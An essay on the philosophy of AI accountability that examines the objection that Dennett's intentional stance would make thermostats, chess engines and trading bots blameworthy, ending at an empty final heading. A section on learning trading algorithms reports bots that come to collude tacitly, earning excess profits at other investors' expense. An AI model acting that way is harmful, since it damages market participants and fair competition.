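# The overgeneration objection to intentional-stance accountability

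## What the intentional stance is, and how it might ground accountability

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do in its position. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named the stance and built a theory of belief on it. People take it toward one another constantly, and sometimes toward dogs, firms and computer programs. Some philosophers have suggested that if a machine's behaviour is best understood as the conduct of a rational agent, the machine may be accountable for that conduct, much as a person would be. The overgeneration objection is that this reasoning would make far too many things accountable, because the same method works on thermostats and chess programs, which nobody blames for what they do.

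### Three stances toward one machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea through a chess-playing computer and a human opponent who wants to know its next move.

The opponent could take the physical stance, which means predicting the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature by tracing the effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle, but for a computer it would take a hopeless amount of work. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

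The opponent could instead take the design stance and predict that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. Someone with a copy of the program can work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing anything about its hardware. The prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

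By 1971 the best chess programs had grown too complex even for their own designers to follow in this way, which left the intentional stance. An opponent taking this stance works out which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the machine has about the board, and expects the machine to make it. This is easier but riskier, since it assumes both that the machine is working and that its design is good. Dennett (1973), in *Mechanism and Responsibility*, notes that the programmers of early chess machines could stay with the design stance and exploit known flaws in the machines' rationality.

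The fuller 1981 version of the strategy has four steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The predictor then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, by crediting it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. Next, the predictor works out what desires it ought to have, starting with basic ones such as food, survival and the absence of pain, and adding whatever it believes to be a means to them. Finally, the predictor expects it to act to further those desires given those beliefs. The 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. The mouse can see the cat, so it believes the cat is there, and it wants both to eat and to stay alive. One can therefore predict that it will go for the cheese without knowing anything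 about mouse brains or this mouse's training.

The interpreter attributes to the mouse the beliefs that a rational creature in its position ought to have, rather than finding them by looking inside it. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality, then assumes less as the creature's weaknesses show up. False beliefs need a special explanation. For example, a man may believe there is a snake on the barstool because he seems to see one. Even then, the predictions are often coarse. In chess, they may only narrow many legal moves to half a dozen sensible ones. An interpreter can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but might say with confidence that the trader won't buy utilities today.

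Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be reliably and extensively predicted from the intentional stance. The stance must add predictive power that we did not already have, which excludes objects such as lecterns. We could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew it would not move, and we chose the belief and desire to fit.

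Dennett's account of what follows from being an intentional system changed. In 1971 he was careful to say that calling something an intentional system means only that ascribing beliefs and desires to it works, not that it really has them. By 1981 he had dropped this caution, writing that any system the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that there is nothing more to believing than being predictable in this way.

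Dennett holds that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success is a matter of fact. An obvious worry is that belief then depends on who is looking, since a clever enough physicist would not need the stance, even for people. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street. They foresee the exact finger movements of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. That pattern is real, and only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can pick it out.

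An argument from interpretability to accountability needs this later, more realist version. Otherwise a machine might be blameworthy from the perspective of a baffled user but blameless from that of the engineer who wrote it. Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, similarly objected to Dennett's essays of the 1970s that if the right stance depends on an observer's goals and skill at explaining, then membership of the moral community could vary between observers, and even from day to day for the same observer.

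### What accountability is

The word "responsible" covers several relations between an agent and an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. This person is causally responsible, but that alone doesn't determine whether they are to blame. Legal liability differs from both causal responsibility and blame, because the law has other purposes, such as compensation. A court might order the person's employer to pay for the damage even though nobody at the firm did anything wrong.

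If the person instead knew about the explosives and flipped the switch out of spite, the act expresses the person's own attitudes and reflects on them. Philosophers call this attributability. Accountability also requires that the agent be a fitting target of moral demands, and of blame for failing to meet them. The two usually go together in adults, but an act can be attributable to an agent who isn't accountable for it. When a four-year-old smashes a brother's toy out of spite, the act expresses the child's own attitudes, yet most parents would think full-blown resentment out of place. Very young children and animals are the standard examples of agents who lack whatever accountability requires.

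Much of the modern discussion of blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson started from how much people care about the attitudes others show them. People respond differently to an injury caused by accident than to the same injury caused by contempt, and for Strawson, holding people responsible consists largely in such responses to the quality of their will. Attitudes matter less in an older view, defended by Moritz Schlick in 1930, that asking who is responsible is just asking where a punishment or reward would be effective. On Schlick's view, any machine that adjusts to feedback would easily count as accountable. But a scolding can improve a dog's habits without the dog having deserved it, and the hard question about machine accountability is whether blame would be deserved, or at least fitting.

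### The argument from interpretability

The sufficiency thesis is the claim that being interpretable as a rational agent is enough to make a system accountable. The argument for it is short:

1. If a system is reliably and extensively predictable as a rational agent, then it has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation ascribes to it, and what it does because of them it does for reasons.
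2. Agents answer for what they do for reasons: it is fitting to demand a justification from them, and to blame them if they had no good one.
3. So a system that is reliably and extensively predictable as a rational agent is accountable for what it does.

The first premise is the theory of *True Believers* with one addition, that whatever acts on its beliefs and desires acts for reasons. The second has considerable support in the literature on human beings. In 1973 Dennett reported that many writers held people responsible for just their intentional actions and the foreseeable results, and that we can find out whether something was an action by seeing whether talk of reasons fits it. Harry Frankfurt held that when people act for their own reasons, whether they could have done otherwise doesn't affect their responsibility. Ordinary excuses also seem to support the premise. If what looked like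 a well-aimed kick turns out to be the effect of an epileptic discharge in the brain, we stop looking for the kicker's motive and stop blaming the kicker.

However, the case of the kick shows only that blame lapses where there were no reasons. The sufficiency thesis requires the converse, that blame is appropriate wherever there were reasons. The examples that make this look obvious nearly all involve adult humans, who can also say what their reasons were, listen to a complaint and think again. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that draws on Gary Watson's account of accountability, ties answerability to the capacities people have when others call them to answer, as well as those they had when they acted. It also requires those who call them to answer to be ready to listen. The first premise does not guarantee that an interpretable system will have an answer to give.

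The phrase "for reasons" is a second weak point in the argument. *Dennett's compatibilism considered*, a dissertation at Rhodes University, grants that responsibility depends on action and action on intentional explanation, but argues that Dennett's kind of intentional explanation is too thin to support either agency or responsibility. If that is right, the argument uses "reason" in two senses. In the first premise a reason is whatever belief and desire make the behaviour predictable, and in the second it is something the agent could offer in its own defence.

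A defender of the thesis can reply that, on Dennett's theory, people have no thicker kind of belief that machines lack, and that anyone who disagrees has to say what that kind of belief is. This has proved difficult. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett points out that the usual proposals ask too much. Some require a genuine believer to be able to put the belief into words, and others require the believer to be conscious of having it, but people seem to hold plenty of beliefs that fail both tests. The reply protects the first premise fairly well but does little for the second, because one can accept that a chess program believes things in the only sense there is and still doubt that believing things is enough for blame.

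The thesis is still attractive because it doesn't require proof of consciousness, which nobody knows how to give for a machine or for another person. It relies on the evidence that people already use with each other. People can resent what a neighbour did if they know roughly what the neighbour knew and wanted, without examining the neighbour's brain. The thesis also answers the objection that a machine "only follows its program". Dennett considers a desk calculator that has to give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. The answer is correct even though the calculator could not have given any other. Similarly, a full causal explanation of behaviour leaves open whether the behaviour was reasonable.

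Selmer Bringsjord, a sceptic about machine agency, uses a robot called PERI to argue the point about programming. PERI either holds on to a globe (the good act) or drops it (the bad one). Its program determines which it does, and humans wrote the program. Bringsjord argues that adding a random element wouldn't help, because chance would then determine the act. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, answers that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape human choices too, so a standard of freedom that PERI fails may be one that no human meets.

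### Who holds it

Dennett, whose theory of belief this is, does not ground accountability in the intentional stance alone. In 1973 he distinguished adopting the intentional stance from treating something as a member of the moral community, two choices that others had run together. Moving from the design stance to the intentional stance, he wrote, "has no moral dimension". A player who takes the chess computer apart after the game has done nothing monstrous, and a hunter who stalks a tiger by working out what it will expect does not thereby owe it anything. Treating something as a member of the moral community is a further step, which he called the personal stance, and the intentional stance is only a precondition for it. He repeated in 1976 that being an intentional system is necessary for being a person but plainly not sufficient, and in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett 1996) he still required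 more, including beliefs about one's own beliefs. Wilson suspects that the whole set of extra conditions is sufficient in practice, but even on that reading interpretability alone is not.

Few others hold the thesis without adding conditions. Christian List's account of free will and Frank Martela's application of it to language-model agents both start from intentional agency but require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023), most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents, if that would mean holding them responsible.

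Sullins comes nearest. For Sullins a robot is a moral agent if it meets three conditions:

- It is significantly autonomous. Sullins means this in the engineer's sense, that no other agent or user directly controls the machine, so a remotely piloted drone fails.
- Its behaviour makes sense only if one ascribes to it an "intention" to do good or harm.
- It behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

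Sullins's model case is a robot nurse that does everything a human nurse does and understands its role in the patient's care. No such robot was available when he wrote. He recommends treating less capable machines roughly as people treat guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the owners and operators.

These conditions, especially the third, seem much more demanding than the bare thesis, but Sullins's tests for them may not be. The robot's intentions need not be intentions in any philosophically rigorous sense. Its belief that it has a duty to the patient can be "merely apparent", as long as the belief moves the machine in the right way and observers can make sense of the behaviour only by ascribing it. So two of the three conditions are tests of interpretability, the third with a moral content, and Sullins grants the other, autonomy in the engineer's sense, to bacteria and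 computer viruses. If interpretability is easy to achieve, then much of what Sullins adds to the thesis may be easy to meet too.

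## The objection: thermostats, chess engines and trading bots

Even simple things can be interpreted as having beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett reports that the intentional strategy works on clams, which won't relax their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed. It also works on apple trees. A grower in a place with late spring storms should plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by building the lightning a better and more obvious path.

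Dennett suspects that some of these attributions are metaphors and others outright frauds. But he declines to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that it is merely useful to treat as if they did, because he expects the attempt either to go on forever or to end in an arbitrary ruling. He rules out objects such as lecterns, but little else. Anyone who bases accountability on his theory of belief therefore has to address cases as simple as clams.

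### The argument in steps

The overgeneration objection is a reductio ad absurdum, according to which the sufficiency thesis should be rejected because it implies something unacceptable.

1. Anything that is interpretable as a rational agent is accountable for what it does. (This is the sufficiency thesis, assumed for the sake of argument.)
2. Thermostats, chess engines and trading bots are interpretable as rational agents.
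3. So thermostats, chess engines and trading bots are accountable for what they do.
4. But they are not accountable for what they do.
5. So the sufficiency thesis is false.

Lines 3 and 5 follow logically from the lines before them, so anyone who rejects the argument has to reject line 1, 2 or 4.

Some defenders deny line 2. They say that a system is interpretable in the relevant sense only if nobody can adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent, and that engineers can explain thermostats without doing so. The degree reply denies line 4, which treats accountability as all or nothing. On this reply, a thermostat has some accountability, but so little that people round it down to none. A blunter reply to line 4 accepts that the devices are accountable, but only in a minimal sense that doesn't involve blame. The threshold reply replaces line 1 with a weaker claim, that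 a system is accountable once its interpretability reaches a certain level or is of a certain kind.

The word "interpretable" has to mean the same thing in lines 1 and 2. A defender who narrows it in line 2 to exclude thermostats also narrows it in line 1, and is then defending a more modest thesis than the original. That may be a good outcome for the defender, but it is still a revision made in response to the objection.

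### Wrong verdicts and missing explanations

People who press the objection often conflate two complaints. One is that the criterion wrongly includes things that plainly do not belong, such as thermostats. A defender can hope to fix this by adding conditions until all such things are excluded.

The other complaint is that the criterion doesn't explain why people are accountable, even where it correctly classifies them as accountable. Narrowing the criterion to exclude counterexamples can't fix this. Suppose a doorman admits only customers taller than five foot six. On a quiet night he might admit every adult and turn away every minor, but height still wouldn't be the reason adults are allowed to drink.

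Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, supports the explanatory complaint with an example from Dennett himself. Dennett had conceded that a sufficiently startling discovery could upset our belief that someone is a moral agent, such as learning that some "people" are organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich asks why this should upset anything if Dennett is right about belief. The puppets' behaviour is as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else's, so they are still intentional systems. Yet Stich and Dennett agree that we wouldn't count them as moral agents. Stich concludes that the kind of belief that matters morally can't be a mere convenience for prediction, which need not correspond to anything in the believer's head. He admits that this is a hunch and that he can't offer much argument for it.

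The example is still strong because the puppets are exactly as predictable as people, so raising the required level of predictability would exclude both or neither. A defender can reply that the Martian is the agent, and that we would have been crediting its beliefs to the puppets by mistake. Once we know about the transmitters, the best way to predict a puppet is to ask what the Martian wants. This seems a fair way to save the verdict, but it depends on where the behaviour comes from, which the sufficiency thesis was supposed to let us ignore. It also requires a controller who wants the puppet to do what it does, and most machines that cause trouble have no such controller.

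Stich gives another pair of examples that bear on explanation. Oscar is a safety engineer who failed to halt an operation that then caused an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble, but he has an excellent excuse, because the entailment depends on a theorem that nobody proved until six months after the accident. Otto had only to memorise a list of rules, one of which was to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. He has no excuse, because he saw the light flash and says it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

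A perfectly rational agent would have drawn both conclusions, so an interpreter who assumed perfect rationality would treat the two men alike. Dennett's strategy lets the interpreter assume less rationality as weaknesses show up, and so describe both cases correctly. But the difference between Oscar and Otto depends on how much we can reasonably expect of a person, and we can't learn that from the success of a predictive strategy. An interpreter who knew Otto well might have predicted his lapse with complete confidence, and Otto would still have had no excuse.

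### The thermostat

Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. The beliefs are about whether the room is at the right temperature, whether the boiler is running, and what to do with the boiler when the room needs warming. He then decides that even this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If someone attached the same mechanism to different sensors and controls, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So at most it believes that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. (Adding senses and skills would pin the meanings down, but then it would no longer be a simple thermostat.)

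Suppose a landlord sets a thermostat to twelve degrees for the winter and an elderly tenant falls ill from the cold. The thermostat worked perfectly. It did what a rational agent would do with the beliefs and the one main desire we attribute to it under the intentional stance, but nobody would blame it.

A defender can answer the thermostat counterexample in two ways without changing the thesis. The first is to deny that the thermostat qualifies as an intentional system. Dennett's definition requires such a system to be extensively as well as reliably predictable, and half a dozen beliefs yield only a handful of predictions. Dennett does call the thermostat an intentional system, but the most degenerate one that could hold our attention for more than a moment. The second way is to accept that it qualifies and ask what it would have to answer for. People answer for what they do intentionally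 and for results they could have foreseen. The thermostat intentionally kept the A from getting too F, but it had no beliefs about cold, let alone about a tenant, so it neither chilled the tenant for a reason nor could have foreseen doing so.

The thermostat is a counterexample to the view that any explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, however meagre, is enough for accountability. A defender who requires more than this can accept that thermostats are not accountable.

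### The chess engine

A chess engine has many states. It tracks every piece and compares long lines of play, and its opponents naturally describe it as having beliefs and desires. In Dennett's example, the computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook, and it doesn't want that. The best engines now play far better than any human, and on the board they come closer than people do to the perfect rationality that an interpreter starts by assuming. If accountability depended on how well that assumption predicts behavior, chess engines would be more accountable for their moves than grandmasters are for theirs.

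List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, raises a similar worry about his own theory, which ties free will to intentional agency. For each position, a chess computer considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best on some objective function, a formula that encodes its goals, which is how decision theory describes a choice. List thinks it would be an over-interpretation to credit the machine with free will, since we can describe it equally well as a system that moves from each state to the next by a fixed rule. He also holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral cognition as well as free will. In his view, non-human animals make choices but arguably lack this capacity. A chess engine surely lacks it too, because it represents no injuries or wrongs.

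The defender can use that last fact to reply that perhaps nobody blames chess engines only because they never do anything wrong. A hermit who spent every waking hour on chess problems would also give no occasion for blame, but we would still think the hermit could be blamed if the occasion arose. If something has never had the chance to misbehave, the absence of blame is poor evidence that it isn't accountable.

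The objector can try raising the stakes by imagining a kidnapper who will kill a hostage if the chess engine wins its next game. The engine wins, and still nobody blames it. Ignorance could explain this, since nobody would blame a human player who hadn't heard about the hostage either. But someone could have told the human player, who would then have had a reason to lose. There is no way to tell the engine, since no arrangement of pieces means that a life is at stake. This suggests that the human player was accountable but had an excuse, whereas the engine was never accountable. A stubborn defender will say it only suggests that the engine lacked information. To settle the matter, we need a machine whose ordinary work can hurt people.

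### The trading bot

Trading bots can cost people a great deal of money. In one such case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, a Singapore court gave the trial judgment in 2019 and the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on the appeal in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded on it using software that placed orders with very little human involvement. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed almost all of this software. It derived a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange's order book, then passed that price through a chain of further strategies. If the book held too few usable orders, the program would have no starting price and would fail. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for selling ether, the currency of the Ethereum network.

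On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed Quoine's own orders on its exchange. According to its chief technical officer, Quoine did about 98% of the market-making there, which means keeping up a steady supply of offers to buy and sell. The program lost its feed of outside prices and stopped creating new orders between ether and bitcoin, and its existing orders dwindled over the next six days. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the thin order book that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price.

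B2C2 sold about 309 ether for just over 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. The majority counted 13 trades, although the dissenting judge referred to seven. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had been mistaken about the price. In Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But computer programs had made the trades with each other around midnight, while no one was watching, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

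Four of the five appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that the knowledge that mattered was the programmer's. B2C2's software was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input. The majority reasoned that such a program does only what its programmer has written, so a court must judge what a party knew by the programmer's state of mind, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed. The question was whether the programmer, Boonen, had set the fallback price when he knew or ought to have known that only a trader making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such mistakes. The courts found that he did not, and the contracts stood. He had first set "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 and later to 10, and he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

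Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades. He thought the majority's test ignored the circumstances in which the contract was made, which normally matter most, and came close to requiring programmers to predict the future. He proposed asking instead what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer seemed obvious to him, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

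None of the judges looked for the relevant knowledge in the program. They disagreed only about whether to adopt the point of view of the programmer beforehand or that of a trader who knew the facts. The dispute was over a contract, and nobody had asked the court whether the software was to blame, so the case settles nothing about accountability. It is useful because the judgments describe in detail what produced behaviour that was easy to interpret and that cost people money.

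The court's findings leave no room for a motive of getting as much bitcoin as possible from the buyer. Boonen didn't have that motive, and the figure of 10 was in the program chiefly to stop it from failing. Yet someone who had watched only the orders that night could have told a convincing story in which the bot saw that the other sellers had gone, realised that the buyer had to buy, and charged 250 times the normal price because it wanted as much bitcoin as it could get. We would think very badly of a human trader who did that.

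A defender can say that this was a bad interpretation and that a more patient observer would have found a better one. According to Mance, B2C2's program regularly sent out offers at the fallback price, which everyone ignored under normal conditions. An observer who had noticed this would have attributed a blander desire to the bot, such as always to have an offer in the market. That seems right, but the bot is interpretable whether the desire attributed to it is bland or wicked, and nobody would blame it in either case.

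The defender also cannot excuse the bot on grounds of ignorance, as they could the chess engine. Suppose B2C2 had given the program a feed of its counterparties' losses and added a line of code that made it keep trading regardless. On Dennett's theory, the program might then believe that its trades were ruining someone, and it would keep making them. We would blame whoever wrote that line. The bot would be no more blameworthy than before, even though it would now have the information whose absence was supposed to excuse it.

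The defender could still argue that people may not blame the bot because there is always a person behind it, as the Martian is behind the puppet. The legal rule fits this explanation well, but the majority stated it only for deterministic algorithms. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". That leaves open what to say when the programmer didn't choose the strategy that did the damage.

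### Bots that learn to collude

Programs of this kind already exist, at least in the laboratory. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a theoretical model of a market in which several speculators have private information about an asset's value. They then ran simulations in which algorithms that learn by trial and error took the speculators' place.

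The market is a version of one that the economist Albert Kyle described in 1985. Informed traders submit orders alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that information, and the price responds to the total. An informed trader who buys heavily reveals what he or she knows and pushes the price up, so cautious trading is more profitable. But when there are several informed traders, each is tempted to trade more aggressively and take the profit before the others do. They would all earn more if they all held back, as members of a cartel would.

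Yang (2025), in slides written for a workshop discussion of the paper, describes the algorithms as Q-learners that play this game over and over, and the question as how they behave once their learning has settled down. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

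new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future profits count. The formula has no term for rivals or for holding back.

Nevertheless, Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms came to earn more than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent", and that this made the market less competitive and less efficient. This happened in two ways. The first, which economists call price-trigger strategies, appeared when noise trading carried little risk and the market contained many investors who pay little attention to information. Each trader holds back as long as the price is consistent with the others holding back, and trades aggressively when the price suggests that one of them has stopped. This works only if the price is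 a fairly clear sign of what the others are doing, which is presumably why noise-trading risk has to be low.

Under other conditions the cause was a bias in learning, which the paper calls over-pruning. An aggressive order may lose money through bad luck. The algorithm then lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and stops choosing them, so it never collects the experience that would correct the mistake. If every algorithm gives up on aggressive orders in this way, they all trade cautiously, and their profits rise as if they had agreed to it.

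Both outcomes are easy to describe from the intentional stance. In the price-trigger case, each trader holds back because it wants to keep making money and believes that the others will retaliate if it trades aggressively. In the over-pruning case, each holds back because it falsely believes that aggressive trading is unprofitable. The interpreter would call the first group conspirators and the second group timid, although both make their extra profits at other investors' expense. Both groups consist of tables of numbers updated by the same rule.

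Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He writes that to collude is to have a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and asks how there can be collusion without agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Economists often use the word for a pattern of prices and profits, which requires neither agreement nor intent. But the sufficiency thesis would imply that at least the price-trigger traders do have the intent, since the best interpretation ascribes it to them, and that they are therefore accountable for a conspiracy. Neither Brown nor Dou and colleagues draw that conclusion.

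It is much harder here to shift the blame to the programmer, because no programmer wrote either strategy or needed to foresee it. A firm that deployed such software might be negligent, and a regulator might reasonably make it pay. But if the firm had taken every reasonable precaution, there might be nobody to blame for the other investors' losses, just as there is nobody to blame for a hailstorm. The lack of a human culprit would not make the table of numbers blameworthy.

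### How little the objector has to prove

The objection needs only two premises, that these devices are interpretable and that they aren't accountable, so it doesn't depend on a theory of accountability. People who think accountability requires consciousness can accept both premises, and so can people who think it requires an ability to respond to moral reasons, or who have no settled opinion. Similarly, we could refute the proposal that anything that ticks is a clock by producing a metronome, without needing a theory of clocks.

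The objector can also grant that thermostats and bots have beliefs and point out that they still aren't accountable. Denying that the machine *really* believes anything, as many people want to do, is a tactical mistake, because it commits the objector to saying what real belief is, the question on which Dennett's defenders are strongest. Dennett himself held that being an intentional system is not enough for membership of the moral community, so one can accept everything in *True Believers* and still press the objection.

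People sometimes blame machines, for example when they swear at computers or kick vending machines, but this does not answer the objection. According to line 4, such blame would be out of place, and people can feel it even so. Most people who have kicked a vending machine would be embarrassed to have to defend their resentment of it.

Still, doing without a theory has two disadvantages. If a defender flatly denies line 4 and says that bots are accountable in some thin sense, the objector can't just repeat that they obviously aren't, but has to say what sort of accountability bots lack and why it matters. The explanatory complaint also requires more than the complaint about verdicts, because it includes the claim that something other than interpretability makes people accountable. The Martian puppets example gives us some reason to believe this but doesn't identify what that something is.

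Some of these devices also support the objection better than others. Line 4 is indisputable for the thermostat, but it is doubtful that so simple a thing is extensively predictable as an agent. As machines become more versatile, line 2 becomes harder to deny and line 4 becomes less obvious, until we reach imaginary robots about which people disagree. B2C2's program is a better example than either extreme. It was complex enough to be interpreted as a trader with its own aims, and its trades threatened other people with heavy losses, yet resenting it for those trades is still absurd.

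## Counting only systems that cannot be explained without beliefs and desires

A defender of the sufficiency thesis can reply that thermostats, chess engines and trading bots are not interpretable as agents in the relevant sense, because we can explain what they do without attributing beliefs and desires to them.

This idea is already part of Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern. The belief and desire ascribed to the lectern fit its behaviour perfectly, but nobody could use them to learn anything new about it.

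In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system that takes inputs and produces outputs in discrete steps has at least one permissible interpretation as an agent. To interpret a system this way, an observer describes an imaginary environment, which represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and marks some events in that environment as successes, which represent what it wants. The interpretation is permissible if the system's actual behaviour would give it the best possible chance of success there. If the system is deterministic, at least one of these interpretations fits its behaviour and no other. In that interpretation, the system believes that any departure from what it actually does would permanently rule out success. A coin-tossing machine can be interpreted as an agent that believes its actions make no difference to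 its success.

So we learn nothing about a system from the fact that its behaviour is consistent with some set of beliefs and desires. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a stricter consistency test, in which a system's internal workings, as well as its behaviour, must fit a reading on which it holds beliefs and acts on them as well as possible. But McGregor and colleagues note that the conditions for a closely related kind of interpretation are also fairly weak. The defender needs a standard for judging which of the many permissible interpretations are better or more natural, and McGregor and colleagues add that their own framework does not provide one.

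### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asked why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires when chemical explanations are broader and deeper. One answer is that we often don't know the chemistry. Another is that we need no justification, because we may look at the animal however we like. Bennett thought that much of Dennett's writing sounded like this second answer, and that this was how thermostats came to count as having beliefs and desires. His own answer was that beliefs and desires can group together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

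He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. A single link between a stimulus and a movement explains all of this behaviour, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. A second animal gets food by running, swimming, climbing and killing, in response to various smells and sounds. In each episode the animal could do something to get food and did it, though no single stimulus or kind of movement is common to them all. Someone who notices this pattern can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, or that it will dig for buried food even though nobody has seen it dig.

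Bennett calls his requirement the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that no single stimulus-and-response mechanism would cover. The condition allows us to attribute mistaken beliefs. If an animal snaps at a piece of bark blown past by the wind, we can say it took the bark for a fly, provided it pursues flies in other ways and passes up other chances to eat bark.

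A thermostat fails the condition, because one link between temperature and a switch explains everything it does. Bennett accepts that the justification for talking about beliefs comes in degrees, but he thinks some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". He also says that the condition does not depend on the difference between animals and artefacts, so it is not designed to exclude machines.

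However, a chess engine does rather well by this standard. The positions in which it can win a rook may have nothing else in common, and the winning move may involve any piece going in any direction. An opponent who sees that the rook is in danger can predict that the engine will win it somehow. We might call the engine's program a single mechanism, but we could say the same of a brain. Bennett rules out behaviour we can capture by pairing one kind of input with one kind of output, and we can't capture good chess that way.

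### List's requirement of indispensability

Christian List's account of free will contains a test that is meant to exclude chess computers. List holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It can act in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** At least sometimes, it has more than one course of action to choose from.
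- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

The alternatives need to exist only at the level at which we describe the system as an agent. A person choosing from a menu may have several options at that level, even if their brain cells follow deterministic laws. List illustrates control with the example of raising an arm to vote "yes". The intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if, in similar circumstances, the voter would raise the arm with that intention and wouldn't raise it without it. The exact state of the voter's brain is too specific to be the cause in this sense, since the arm would have gone up in many slightly different brain states.

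To decide whether a system meets these conditions, List asks what explaining it requires. In the first version of the paper, from late 2024, a system had to be one that it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. People usually meet this requirement. For example, political scientists explain votes by supposing that voters face a choice between parties, compare them and pick one. List thinks that without such assumptions we would have to replace our whole way of explaining human behaviour.

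The chess computer seems to pass as well, since it chooses moves by their scores on an objective function, which we can call V:

chosen move = the legal move that leads to the position with the highest V

List's rival description, with its fixed rule for getting from one state to the next, has a different form:

next position = f(current position)

The function f maps each position to exactly one successor, the position the computer would have "chosen". This description yields the same predictions without mentioning options, goals or choices. Because we don't need to view the machine as an agent, List denies that it has free will, and he says the same of the thermostat.

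A defender of the sufficiency thesis can borrow List's test and say that a system is accountable if we can't adequately explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent. This condition is called explanatory indispensability. List does not defend the thesis himself, since he treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

List concedes in a footnote that the redescription may not get rid of the goal. If we can specify f only by saying that it picks whatever maximises V, we have rewritten the old description in new notation. We could avoid mentioning V by listing every position with its successor, but nobody could write out such a list for chess, and it would not show a reader what the moves had in common. We could also copy out the computer's program, which is usable. But the program scores the available moves and selects the best, which is why the machine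 looked like a chooser in the first place.

The redescription also applies to too many things. Any deterministic system has a function f that maps each complete state to the next, so if human bodies are deterministic, each of us has one too. List doesn't think this would deprive people of free will, so the mere existence of f can't disqualify the chess computer. To disqualify it, f must explain the computer at least as well as its goals do, and showing that requires some way of comparing explanations.

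### Comparing agents with devices

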